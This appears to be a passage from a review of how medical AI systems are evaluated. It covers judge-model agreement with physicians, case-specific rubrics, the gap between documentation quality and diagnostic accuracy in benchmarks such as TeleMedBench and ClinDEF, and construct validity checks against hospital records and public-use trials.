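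The newspaper gives no scores and cites no published study, so it is hard to know how far to trust the result. If the top two models were nearly tied, chance could have produced the different winners. The doctors and the AI graders may also have worked from different instructions. All five models were old by then. *ClinicalMC* (2026) tests decisions at successive stages of a patient's care. Three experts with over ten years' experience used the same criteria as the judge model, and the experts and the model both ranked DeepSeek-V3 first.

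Even so, the Beijing ratings suggest that small panels are risky. If doctors in two regions mark differently, a benchmark with graders from only one region partly measures how well a system suits local habits. A single strict reviewer can also skew the scores. Nkansah and colleagues compared Doctorina with doctors and general-purpose models, and assigned one main reviewer to each output. One person reviewed 104 of the 150 cases for the general-purpose models. Other reviewers had graded Doctorina earlier, so if this person was unusually harsh, the comparison was unfair to the general-purpose models.

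### Strict on one task, lenient on another

Buckley and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of doctors and judge models. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from doctors and AI systems in seven studies. They gave the same answers and rubrics to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5. Two scores agree if they differ by no more than one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or by no more than 10% of the maximum on other scales.

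| Task | Doctors with one another | Best of the three models with doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in *New England Journal of Medicine* cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Diagnosis in emergency cases | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Reasoning in consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Reasoning in "landmark" diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Decisions about care | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The last column makes the models look better than any one of them is, because it shows only the best model for each task, and that model varies. On the landmark cases, which have a 19-point rubric, GPT-5 agreed with the doctors only 30% of the time and Claude 28%. Gemini gave these answers an average of 74%, the same as the doctors, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. A system's score could therefore be 17 percentage points lower if a benchmark used Claude as the judge instead of Gemini. No fixed correction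 would help, since Claude marked the journal cases 17 points lower than the doctors did but the emergency cases 4 points higher.

Doctors also find the landmark cases hard to mark. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two physicians who graded a model's answers to six of these cases agreed with a kappa of only 0.42. However, the model's median score was 97%, and small differences in grading can produce a low kappa when nearly every answer gets close to full marks.

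GPT-5-mini has also been stricter than doctors in one study and more lenient in another. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) had five copies of the model vote on each mark and compared the results with one haematologist's marks on 1,007 items. The weighted kappa was 0.80. The model was stricter on 10.7% of the items and the doctor on 7.1%, mostly because the model marked some partly correct answers as wrong. In *ROUNDS*, two resident physicians confirmed only 68.7% of the diagnoses that GPT-5-mini had accepted as matches. Voting can even out random errors, but five copies of the same model may all make the same systematic error.

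Given these results, it is risky to approve a judge for one task and use it for another. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to match diagnoses because HealthBench's own evaluation found that the model agreed with doctors at an expert level. That is a good reason to try GPT-4.1, but its grading still needs to be checked on diagnosis matching. The study also sets the temperature to 0 to make the grading repeatable, but this doesn't make it more accurate. Buckley and colleagues warn that capable judges can be poorly calibrated and systematically biased, citing a 2026 scoping review of judge models in healthcare and six other works.

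A judge model could abstain and leave uncertain cases to a doctor, but few do. In the German study, physicians declined to give a verdict more often as the questions got harder. Seven of the nine judge models abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations, and two of the strongest never did.

Training a judge on a few local examples may help. Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron, based on the open model Qwen3-32B, on doctors' scores. For the landmark cases, training on 93 graded answers to two cases raised its agreement with the doctors from 46% to 61%. Adding five graded examples to the prompt was less reliable and lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new grading by doctors. It is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, so patient records can stay there.

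PrecepTron learns its panel's preferences, including any mistakes, and it can't fix a weak rubric. The team used it to grade GPT-5's answers after roughly the first 40 words of each journal case. GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its top ten in 42% of cases and ranked it first in 12%. On the landmark cases, it reached at least 80% of the maximum score from an equally short extract. Buckley and colleagues suggest that rubrics may be rewarding good guesses, in which case even a judge that agreed perfectly with doctors would reward them too.

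### A separate rubric for each case

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tried to capture doctors' judgement more directly. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 clinical encounters. The rubrics were used to grade notes by Hyperscribe, an AI tool that turns a recorded visit into chart entries. They cover documentation quality and don't test whether the diagnosis was right.

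Each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes, then wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. A judge model scored both notes three times, and the team accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. The judge was very consistent, with a median difference of zero between repeated scores. The best notes scored a median of 83 points above the worst, but this gap partly reflects the selection of rubrics, since the team kept only the 3,060 out of 5,797 that passed the test.

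OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for each case. To compare them, the team ranked ten notes per case with each rubric and calculated Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten notes form 45 pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 32 pairs in the same order and 13 in the opposite order. These are the ranges of the median results for seven versions of Hyperscribe:

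| Version of Hyperscribe | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's rubric and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. This is partly because agreement between clinicians fell as the notes improved. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and it is harder to rank ten notes consistently when most of them are good, an effect Shah and colleagues call ceiling compression. This effect does not explain why agreement with o3 held steady or rose slightly, so they conclude that o3's rubrics had also become better at ranking notes.

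Three things weaken the comparison as evidence about doctors. The same judge model applied every rubric, so these figures don't measure how well doctors agree when they mark notes themselves. Every rubric also had to include one criterion for completeness and one for avoiding repetition, which would push the rankings closer together. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, employed or contracted four of the authors and paid for the clinicians' work.

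A clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 and one from o3 cost about two cents, a difference large enough to matter. Shah and colleagues recommend using the cheap rubrics to catch problems after each software update and the clinicians' rubrics to check the cheap ones.

### Expert opinion or graded evidence

A judge can apply a criterion perfectly and still give the wrong mark if the criterion is wrong. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench's rubrics rely on doctors' opinions instead of the strongest clinical evidence, so they can turn regional habits and one doctor's preferences into a standard for everyone. They are especially concerned about poorer countries, because local guidelines there may differ and HealthBench has few cases of neglected tropical diseases.

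A doctor in London might write a rubric for a feverish child without mentioning malaria. In western Kenya, a reply that left out a malaria test could be dangerous, but it would still get full marks under that rubric. HealthBench drew on doctors from many countries, which makes the whole set less dependent on any one place, but the rubric for an individual conversation can still reflect the habits of only a few doctors.

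Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and giving more weight to stronger evidence. They would rate the evidence with GRADE, a widely used system that grades certainty from very low to high. They would also allow exceptions for local circumstances and eventually take patients' outcomes into account.

Guidelines don't cover most of what happens in a conversation. In HealthBench's insulin example, a guideline can specify when the woman needs the drug, but it gives much less help with how to answer her fear of needles, so someone has to judge what earns points for that part of the reply. Many guideline recommendations also rest on expert opinion because nobody has run a good trial. A benchmark that scored only well-proven advice would leave out much of the consultation.

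This is a good argument for keeping expert criteria, but it does little to justify hiding their sources. The instruction to call an ambulance for the man with chest pain comes from a guideline, while a criterion about how to calm him down may be one doctor's view. A benchmark could label each criterion with its source and report results for guideline-based and opinion-based criteria separately. Local doctors could then review the opinion-based ones before their hospital relied on the score.

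Buckley and colleagues suggest another way to adapt a benchmark: have local physicians grade a small set of answers, then train the judge on those grades. That could make the grading fit local practice better, but someone would still have to add the malaria test to the rubric.

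## Whether a good medical record shows a good diagnosis

Suppose the man with chest pain is having a heart attack, but a system questions him, decides that he has heartburn and writes a note. The note records his age, the forty minutes of pressure and the sweating under the right headings, then gives heartburn as the diagnosis and an antacid as the treatment. A grader who only compares the note with the conversation will find nothing wrong, because recognizing that the diagnosis, the most important line, is wrong requires knowing about the heart attack.

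Graders judge documentation quality mostly by whether the note matches what the patient and the system said, but they judge diagnostic accuracy by what the patient had. Every consultation with an AI system leaves a transcript, so it is easy to check the note against it. Finding out what the patient had can take weeks of tests, and with many online patients nobody ever finds out. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to treat a good note as a sign of a good diagnosis.

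### What documentation instruments score

The best-known instrument for rating clinical notes is probably the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9. Raters use it to score nine qualities of a note, including whether it is accurate, thorough, organised and succinct. A newer version, PDSQI-9, is for summaries written by language models. Accuracy is the quality most likely to involve the diagnosis, but a rater working from the patient's chart alone can only check whether the note agrees with it.

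Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, criticise both instruments for judging the note as a whole, which leaves a lot to the rater's opinion. A SOAP rubric is more specific. The one in *Beyond the Individual*, the study of the Aegle system, comes from China's assessment scheme for resident doctors and divides 100 points among the four headings:

| Heading | Points | Largest items |
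|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 25 | Symptoms and their course (5); lifestyle, psychological and social factors (5); separate description of each problem (5) |
| Objective | 15 | Physical examination (8); laboratory and other tests (5) |
| Assessment | 25 | Risk factors and other health problems (10) |
| Plan | 35 | Non-drug treatment (15); drugs or surgery (10) |

The correct main diagnosis earns only 2 points out of 100, while advice on diet, exercise and behaviour can earn 15. A wrong diagnosis also loses at least 3 of the 4 points for diagnostic evidence, for a total direct loss of about 5 points. The rubric requires drugs to match the diagnosis, so a lenient grader could even give full marks for an antacid prescribed after a wrong diagnosis of heartburn.

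Other instruments grade the reasoning in the note. Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, applied one called Revised-IDEA to hospital admission notes by trainee doctors in New York and Cincinnati. Each note got a score of 0, 1 or 2 for its differential diagnosis and another for its explanation. To get a 2 for the differential, the trainee had to name specific diseases, rather than write something as vague as "cardiac", and say which was more likely.

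Raters agreed well on these scores, with intraclass correlations of 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. But neither score depends on whether the patient had any of the diseases in the note. In Cincinnati, the program that best predicted the differential score gave 0 to a note with fewer than two diagnoses, 2 to a note with two diagnoses and wording that ranked them, and 1 to the rest. This program would give full marks to "Heartburn, less likely a pulled muscle" for the man with chest pain.

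### Ninety good notes and seventy right diagnoses

Suppose a hospital reviews 100 consultations and finds that 90 have good notes and 70 have right diagnoses. It still doesn't know how many patients had a good note and a wrong diagnosis. Several answers fit the same two totals:

| | Fewest possible | If notes and diagnoses are unrelated | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good note, right diagnosis | 70 | 63 | 60 |
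| **Good note, wrong diagnosis** | **20** | **27** | **30** |
| Poor note, right diagnosis | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Poor note, wrong diagnosis | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Thirty diagnoses are wrong and only ten notes are poor, so at least 20 of the wrong diagnoses must have good notes. In general, if G of N consultations have good notes and W have wrong diagnoses, the number x with both satisfies

max(0, G + W − N) ≤ x ≤ min(G, W)

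The difference matters if the hospital wants to use notes to find errors. If 20 good notes have a wrong diagnosis, so do all ten poor notes, and a doctor who reviews the poor notes will catch ten of the 30 errors. If 30 good notes have a wrong diagnosis, the same review will catch none, and the risk of a wrong diagnosis is 33% for patients with good notes, slightly above the 30% for all patients.

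At least 22% of the good notes contain a wrong diagnosis. Finding the actual share for a system requires scoring both the note and the diagnosis for each case and counting the combinations.

### Tidy notes and right diagnoses in TeleMedBench

TeleMedBench's 18-field check of the final note looks only at layout, not at whether the content is true. Zhu and colleagues also report how often each model's diagnosis was acceptable. These are some of the results, with the range for the combination that should worry a hospital most:

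| Model | Diagnosis passed | Note layout passed | Layout passed but diagnosis failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna (high) | 39% | 89% | 50 to 61% |
| GPT-6-Astra (high) | 67% | 94% | 27 to 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 77% | 86% | 9 to 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 80% | 75% | 0 to 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 79% | 17% | 0 to 17% |

The words in brackets are the models' reasoning settings. The last column uses the formula above, on the assumption that both pass rates cover the same consultations.

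GPT-6-Luna got the diagnosis wrong but wrote a correctly formatted note in at least half of its consultations. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed twice as many patients correctly, but most of its notes broke the required format. Across all 36 configurations in the full results, the correlation between the pass rates for diagnosis and note format is about −0.44, though this figure is rough because several configurations are the same model at different settings. Still, a hospital that chose a system by the format of its notes would tend to get worse diagnoses.

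The layout check probably measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, which has little to do with medicine. Claude Opus 5.5's layout pass rate rose from 70% at its "high" reasoning setting to 86% at "max", while its diagnosis pass rate stayed at 77%.

A separate TeleMedBench check is closer to what most people mean by an accurate record. It compares the note and recorded orders with the conversation, and a system fails if they contain serious contradictions or complete fabrications. GPT-6-Luna passed in 100% of consultations (rounded), but 61% of its diagnoses failed. Nearly all of its wrong diagnoses therefore came with a record that passed this check.

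Zhu and colleagues tell the grader of the record to ignore medical errors that the system already made in the conversation, so that one error doesn't count twice. This is sensible in a benchmark that scores the diagnosis separately, but the 100% is misleading if a company quotes it alone as evidence that its system is accurate.

A correct diagnosis with a poor note can also harm the patient. *Beyond the Individual* describes a 73-year-old man with biopsy-confirmed prostate cancer. The remaining task was to establish how dangerous the cancer was and how badly it was blocking his urine. Two of the systems left out his blood pressure and urinary symptom score. Another, MDAgents, left out the measurement of urinary retention that determined how urgently he needed treatment for the blockage. A surgeon reading these notes would know the diagnosis but have to collect the missing facts again.

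### Questions that never reach the note

A note can cover only what came up in the consultation. For example, if the system never asks a man with chest pain whether he takes sildenafil, his note won't mention the drug, and a grader who compares the note with the transcript won't notice the omission.

Gupta and colleagues' metrics have this limit. Their company, Suki, makes an ambient scribe, a program that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. To find omissions, a judge model checks whether the note wrongly left out each fact in the transcript. This works for a scribe because the doctor is responsible for the questions. A consultation system asks its own questions, so it could get a perfect score on omissions by asking very little.

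One remedy is to score the history against a medical guideline as well as the transcript. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* with a benchmark called EPAG. It has 520 invented patients, covering 26 diseases that a doctor can reasonably identify by conversation alone. Clinicians listed the facts that matter for each disease and gave each fact a weight of 1 or 2.

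A system questions the patient for five turns and earns points for each piece of information that matches the list. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads the conversation and makes the diagnosis. These are some of the results:

| Who asked the questions | Weighted history score | Correct first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.12 | 74.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.12 | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.75 | 64.6% |
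| Human clinicians | 7.29 | 68.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 7.22 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.51 | 58.5% |

The two scores correlate at about 0.88 across all 11 models, so models that take fuller histories usually lead to more correct diagnoses. As with MedDDC-Eval, though, this may only mean that stronger models do better at most things.

Results for the same models under different conditions suggest that a fuller history often doesn't improve the diagnosis. When Seo and colleagues extended the consultations from five turns to as many as nine, the models collected more of the listed facts but didn't diagnose more accurately. Three Qwen models also scored higher on history in Korean but higher on diagnosis in English. In Korean they asked about a wide range of symptoms, while in English they kept asking about one symptom, so they collected fewer separate facts but made the diagnosis clearer.

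The way EPAG counts facts may explain some of this. The system offers the patient a list of possible answers, and every option the patient doesn't choose counts as a symptom the patient doesn't have. One question about chest tightness with five options therefore produces five pieces of information. These negative findings can be useful, but a system can also raise its score by offering longer lists. GPT-4o-mini may also have been too weak to make good use of the additional facts, and a stronger model might have diagnosed more of the patients.

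### What doctors complain about

A grader can check a note more reliably if the questions are narrow. Gupta and colleagues started from a year of feedback on Suki's notes, with 10,801 ratings and 3,496 written comments. Among dissatisfied users, 10% mentioned the common complaint that information appeared in the wrong section.

The team planted 11 kinds of defect in 40 notes from a public dataset called ACI-bench, such as a treatment plan in the middle of the patient's history. When a judge model got the complaint about misplaced text as one broad question, it flagged every note with such a defect, but it also flagged 70% of the notes that the team had left alone. Youden's J combines these results:

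J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of defective notes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of unaltered notes that it passes. J is their sum minus 1, so the broad question scored 1 + 0.30 − 1 = 0.30. The team then asked the judge about one pair of sections at a time, for example whether any sentence in the history contains a plan. This raised J to 0.72.

Across all the defects, the narrow judges found a median of 95% of the planted errors. Common measures of similarity to a reference note changed by at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the defects would hardly have affected scores on a benchmark that used them.

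The reference notes were also worse than expected. Clinicians found unsupported statements in 32 of the 40, and all 40 left out something the doctor and patient had discussed. In one case, the patient had pain in the right arm, but the note describes an examination of the left wrist. A system that wrote a more faithful note would lose points for differing from this one.

Errors in real notes were much harder to detect than planted ones. Only 24% of the judges' flags matched misplaced text that clinicians had marked, and the judges found only 13% of the marked problems. Across 1,446 notes from daily use, doctors tended to give lower ratings to notes with more defects, but the correlation was only −0.15.

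None of these metrics measures whether the diagnosis is right. That is reasonable for a scribe, since the doctor in the room makes the diagnosis. But a company that reuses the metrics for a system that works alone needs to add a test of whether the diagnosis is right.

### What it means when doctors accept a draft

Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose letting doctors' edits grade the notes. Both work for Knowtex, a company that makes documentation software. Their metric, effort reduction, is the share of a draft that the doctor keeps:

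effort reduction = words kept / words in the draft

The real calculation uses tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Across more than a million signed visits in 13 specialties, doctors kept 97.99% of the text in Knowtex's drafts without changing its content. The figure was 98.9% in nephrology and 96.8% in primary care. If formatting changes also count as edits, the overall figure is at least 95.7%.

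This figure is useful evidence about workload. Every draft from the period went to the doctor, so the company didn't raise the figure by showing only its best drafts. The figure could not have been this high if doctors had needed to rewrite large parts of most notes.

The share of a draft's words that the doctor keeps is much weaker evidence that the notes are right. In a 500-word draft, 2% is ten words, and one word can change the diagnosis. If a draft gives a man with chest pain a diagnosis of "heartburn" and his doctor replaces it with "acute coronary syndrome", the doctor has kept 499 of the 500 words, so the draft scores 99.8%. If the doctor misses the error, it scores 100%. Text that the doctor adds doesn't lower the score either, so a draft that should have mentioned an ambulance but didn't could also score 100%.

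Kang and Zhang acknowledge that doctors sometimes sign notes with mistakes, so a doctor's acceptance of a note doesn't show that it is correct. The company checks a sample of signed notes for factual consistency but hasn't published the results. Kang and Zhang also withhold how much of each final note the software wrote, how many drafts doctors never signed, and how much the results varied between visits. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether doctors approved the medical content or just left standard phrases unchanged.

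The variation between specialties doesn't settle this question. Kang and Zhang argue that a working metric would show more corrections in psychiatry and primary care, because notes there are more varied and less standardised. But the same pattern would appear if the high scores in other specialties came from standard phrases that doctors rarely edit.

Knowtex's system uses the signed note from one visit to help write the next, so a wrong diagnosis could pass from note to note and count as accepted text each time. The company also trains its models on doctors' corrections, which could improve the notes but could also teach the models to write things that doctors tend not to question.

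As a partial remedy, the benchmark's rules call for recording how long doctors spend reviewing each draft. If a doctor accepts a long note within seconds, the acceptance is weak evidence that the note is accurate.

A small trial shows why edits matter. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 17 doctors in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital to write discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients, either from scratch or by editing drafts from a language model. Eye specialists then graded the documents without knowing who or what had written them.

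On average, doctors who edited drafts finished a summary about 59 seconds faster than those who wrote from scratch and a referral letter about 53 seconds slower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The edited documents were better than those written from scratch in most of the six areas of quality. Unedited drafts were the fastest to produce and had the lowest quality, although they would score perfectly on KnowBench's metric. The trial used a small model from early 2025, so current drafts may need less editing.

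The trial's quality scores also did not measure whether a diagnosis was correct. "Medical accuracy" meant how fully a document covered the information in the patient's record, and a "hallucination" was text that was factually wrong, inconsistent or unrelated to the record. The records already contained notes from the patients' hospital stays for conditions such as cataract and retinal detachment, so the doctors did not have to make a diagnosis. A document that repeated a wrong diagnosis from the record could still have scored well for accuracy.

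### How to report a score that mixes the two

Some rubrics put the diagnosis and the rest of the consultation into one total. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ClinDEF*, had 15 models question simulated patients and then order tests. Five judge models graded each consultation out of 100, with 30 points for the diagnosis. The other 70 covered questions about the main symptom, the completeness of the history, the evidence for each conclusion, the choice of tests, the alternative diagnoses and the handling of uncertainty. Tang and colleagues also report how often each model named the right disease, which makes it possible to take the total apart:

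| Model | Right disease | Diagnosis points (of 30) | All other points (of 70) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 72.9% | 24.0 | 46.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.7% | 22.5 | 47.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.7% | 23.3 | 45.3 | 68.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.6% | 21.8 | 43.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 15.9 | 36.8 | 52.7 |

GPT-5-mini came second on the total but only seventh on naming the disease. Its total is high because it had the best score on the other 70 points, helped by its handling of uncertainty. The differences in accuracy near the top are small enough to be due to chance, but a reader who saw only the totals wouldn't know to check them.

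Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model, took the most complete histories. It scored 3.8 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 2.6 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which diagnosed far more patients correctly. All the models, including Qwen, did badly on this item.

The 30 diagnosis points also can't replace a simple measure of accuracy, because a wrong diagnosis can earn some of them. In one case, a parent reported that a child was irritable and sweated heavily from the head at night. The child had rickets, but Llama-4-Scout diagnosed a disorder of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as sweating. The model received 10 of the 30 points for the diagnosis and 8 out of 10 for its list of alternatives.

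The SOAP scores in *Beyond the Individual* should be treated the same way. The study tested six ways of using one language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the ClinicalBench cases. Two prompt the model to reason in steps or explore several lines of reasoning, and three have it play a team of specialists.

| Method | SOAP score | Reasoning score | Readability | Right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.6 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 25.6% |
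| Reasoning in steps | 60.3 | 64.7 | 76.9 | 39.6% |
| Several lines of reasoning | 62.3 | 66.5 | 78.5 | 38.0% |
| MedAgents (team) | 54.5 | 59.9 | 72.0 | 39.2% |
| MDAgents (team) | 56.5 | 68.4 | 78.8 | 25.7% |
| Aegle (team) | 63.0 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 46.9% |

The study presents Aegle's accuracy as consistent with the improvement in its notes, and the two do agree for Aegle. MDAgents is the exception, because it raised the SOAP score by almost 18 points and the reasoning score by about the same amount, but its accuracy rose by the equivalent of two more correct diagnoses in 1,500 cases. MedAgents wrote lower-scoring notes than MDAgents but diagnosed many more patients correctly.

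MDAgents' notes were also the most readable, and fluent writing may have influenced the judge model's reasoning scores. The reasoning rubric includes points for presentation and overall impression. Doctors' reasoning scores correlated with the judge's at 0.86 and 0.84 on the study's two datasets, but the doctors applied the same rubric to the same finished notes, so polished writing could have swayed them too. Researchers could test this by giving graders a plain and a polished version of a note with the same wrong diagnosis. If the polished version got a higher reasoning score, the graders would be rewarding style.

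Anyone who publishes a mixed score should therefore report diagnostic accuracy separately and recalculate the rest without the items that depend on the diagnosis. This leaves 70 points in ClinDEF and 92 in the SOAP rubric, which loses 4 points for naming the diagnoses and 4 for the evidence behind them. Researchers could then choose a passing mark for the notes in advance and publish how many good notes and how many poor notes had right and wrong diagnoses. This would show whether MDAgents' better notes were for patients it diagnosed correctly or made wrong diagnoses look more convincing.

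### Why records still deserve a score

The best argument for documentation metrics is that somebody else will use the record. If the system sends the man with chest pain to hospital, the emergency doctor will want to know when the pain began, what he has taken and what he is allergic to. A note that leaves out his brother's nitroglycerin tablet could cause trouble even if "suspected acute coronary syndrome" is correct, because the man may be too ill to repeat his history by the time he arrives.

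A written explanation also gives the next doctor a chance to correct a wrong diagnosis. "Heartburn" alone doesn't show whether the system evaluated the possibility of a heart attack. If the note reads "heartburn; heart attack unlikely because the pain eased with nitroglycerin", a cardiologist can see at once that the reasoning is wrong, because relief from nitroglycerin doesn't rule out a heart attack. The language model may have reached its answer another way, but the cardiologist can still check whether the stated reason is sound.

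Hospitals could do some of this checking automatically. The best language model that Schaye and colleagues tested in New York was fairly good at identifying the notes with the lowest and highest scores for the differential diagnosis. For each group, it rated a note from that group as more likely to belong there than a note from outside it nearly 90% of the time. A hospital could use such a model to send notes without a proper differential to a doctor for review. This might catch some poor reasoning, but Schaye and colleagues describe the link between poor documentation and diagnostic error only as a hypothesis, and the check would miss a wrong diagnosis that a doctor had explained well and confidently.

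How much a documentation score matters also depends on how a clinic uses the system. The score matters most when the AI only takes histories for doctors. If the system advises patients without a doctor, good notes can't make up for poor diagnoses, because a patient may act on a diagnosis before anyone reads the note.

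## Whether benchmark scores predict the care patients get

A benchmark awards points to a system that tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, and the case ends there. The score doesn't measure whether a real patient would have described his pain clearly, understood the advice or followed it. Some researchers therefore argue that a benchmark score shouldn't count until someone has checked it against practice. In 2023, the viewpoint *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* already called for randomised trials of AI assistants.

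### Validating the benchmark before the model

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) make this argument most fully in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Nobody can observe diagnostic reasoning directly, so benchmark makers choose tasks that seem to require it, score models on them, and then make claims about the models' reasoning. Unless someone compares the scores with something outside the test, those claims depend on how convincing the tasks look.

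Researchers have studied how doctors' medical exam scores relate to their later careers, but Alaa and colleagues see no good reason to assume that the same exams work for language models. Yet when they reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years, they found that 60% of the studies used public benchmarks based on medical exams.

Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of intelligence and depression, and they traditionally look for three kinds of evidence:

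| Kind of validity | Question | Possible check for a chest-pain benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Do scores match results outside the test? | Do systems with higher scores miss fewer heart attacks in real patients? |
| Content | Do the cases represent the real work? | Are there realistic numbers of patients with heartburn and pulled muscles? |
| Construct (narrow sense) | Do scores agree with other measures of the same ability, but not with measures of different ones? | Does the history score agree with cardiologists' ratings of the questions, but not with a score for the note's layout? |

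Many psychologists now treat all three as evidence for construct validity in the broad sense. MedConsultBench would do poorly on the last check, because 12 of its 22 metrics, the primary ones, rank models in nearly the same order.

Alaa and colleagues would keep public benchmarks, but they want hospitals to test them against their own records and publish the results for each one. The records could stay in the hospital, and developers could choose the benchmarks that the most relevant hospitals had validated.

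### MedQA and hospital records

To show that this is feasible, the team tested MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They matched each question to ten doctors' notes from a large academic hospital. If the right answer was a particular drug or diagnosis, they looked for notes that had it under "Assessment and Plan". They then measured how often each model made the right decision in the real cases, and how often it did so when it had also answered the matching exam question correctly:

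α = P(correct on real case | correct on MedQA)

If MedQA predicted real decisions perfectly, α would be close to 1.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Llama 3 came second to last on the exam but first on the real cases. GPT-4 fell from second place to sixth, partly because it often gave no answer to the hospital notes. The correlation between the first two columns is about −0.06. With only seven models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7, so the experiment can't show that MedQA is useless for ranking models.

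Alaa and colleagues conclude that α is little higher than a model's overall accuracy on real cases. This is true of GPT-4 but less true of some other models. If all the columns cover the same questions, Biomerge was right on 49% of the real cases when it had answered the exam question correctly and about 19% when it hadn't. MedQA may therefore give a fair idea of which topics a particular model handles well, even if it's a poor guide to which model a hospital should buy.

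The exam also differs from the notes in content. It has relatively more questions about diagnosis and fewer about treatment, and its patient descriptions contain far fewer medical concepts than real notes, which are full of irrelevant detail. The exam also supplies answer options, and every model did worse when the team added more of them. Some of the drop may come from the matching, because two patients on the same drug can have little else in common.

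These results show that the check is possible, but because MedQA is an exam, they don't show that a consultation benchmark such as TeleMedBench would also fail it.

### Measuring abilities instead of tasks

Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that a total score doesn't explain what kinds of errors a system makes or predict how it will do on a new task. For example, GPT-4 passed Japan's medical licensing exam, but language models taking it sometimes chose answers that a doctor must never choose.

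Sun and colleagues propose deciding which underlying abilities, or constructs, matter and then designing tests for each. Experts can name the constructs, as when they list the communication skills a doctor needs. Researchers can also look for them with factor analysis, which finds groups of tasks on which scores rise and fall together. In one study that Sun and colleagues cite, three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained 82% of the variation in language models' scores on 27 tasks. Someone who knew a model's level on each factor could estimate how well it would do on a new task that needs the same abilities.

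The tests could be exams, simulated conversations or observation of real work. To measure empathy, an actor could talk to the system while pretending to have just received tragic news. If predictions of the system's success were good enough, a clinic could accept its answer when success was clear, reject it when failure was likely, and have doctors check only the borderline cases.

Sun and colleagues propose this plan but don't test it on a medical system. The results of factor analysis also depend on which models are in the sample. Factor analysis of MedConsultBench's 19 models would probably produce a single factor, general quality, which wouldn't help predict whether a system is safe with drugs but poor at taking histories. Sun and colleagues would keep benchmarks and improve them with methods such as item response theory. They also warn that constructs developed for people may not fit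 AI systems.

### When the public uses the chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots help ordinary people. The Oxford team gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of a medical problem, such as a blood clot in the lung or gallstones, and told them to imagine having it at home. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be causing the problem. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

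When the models got the full description, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

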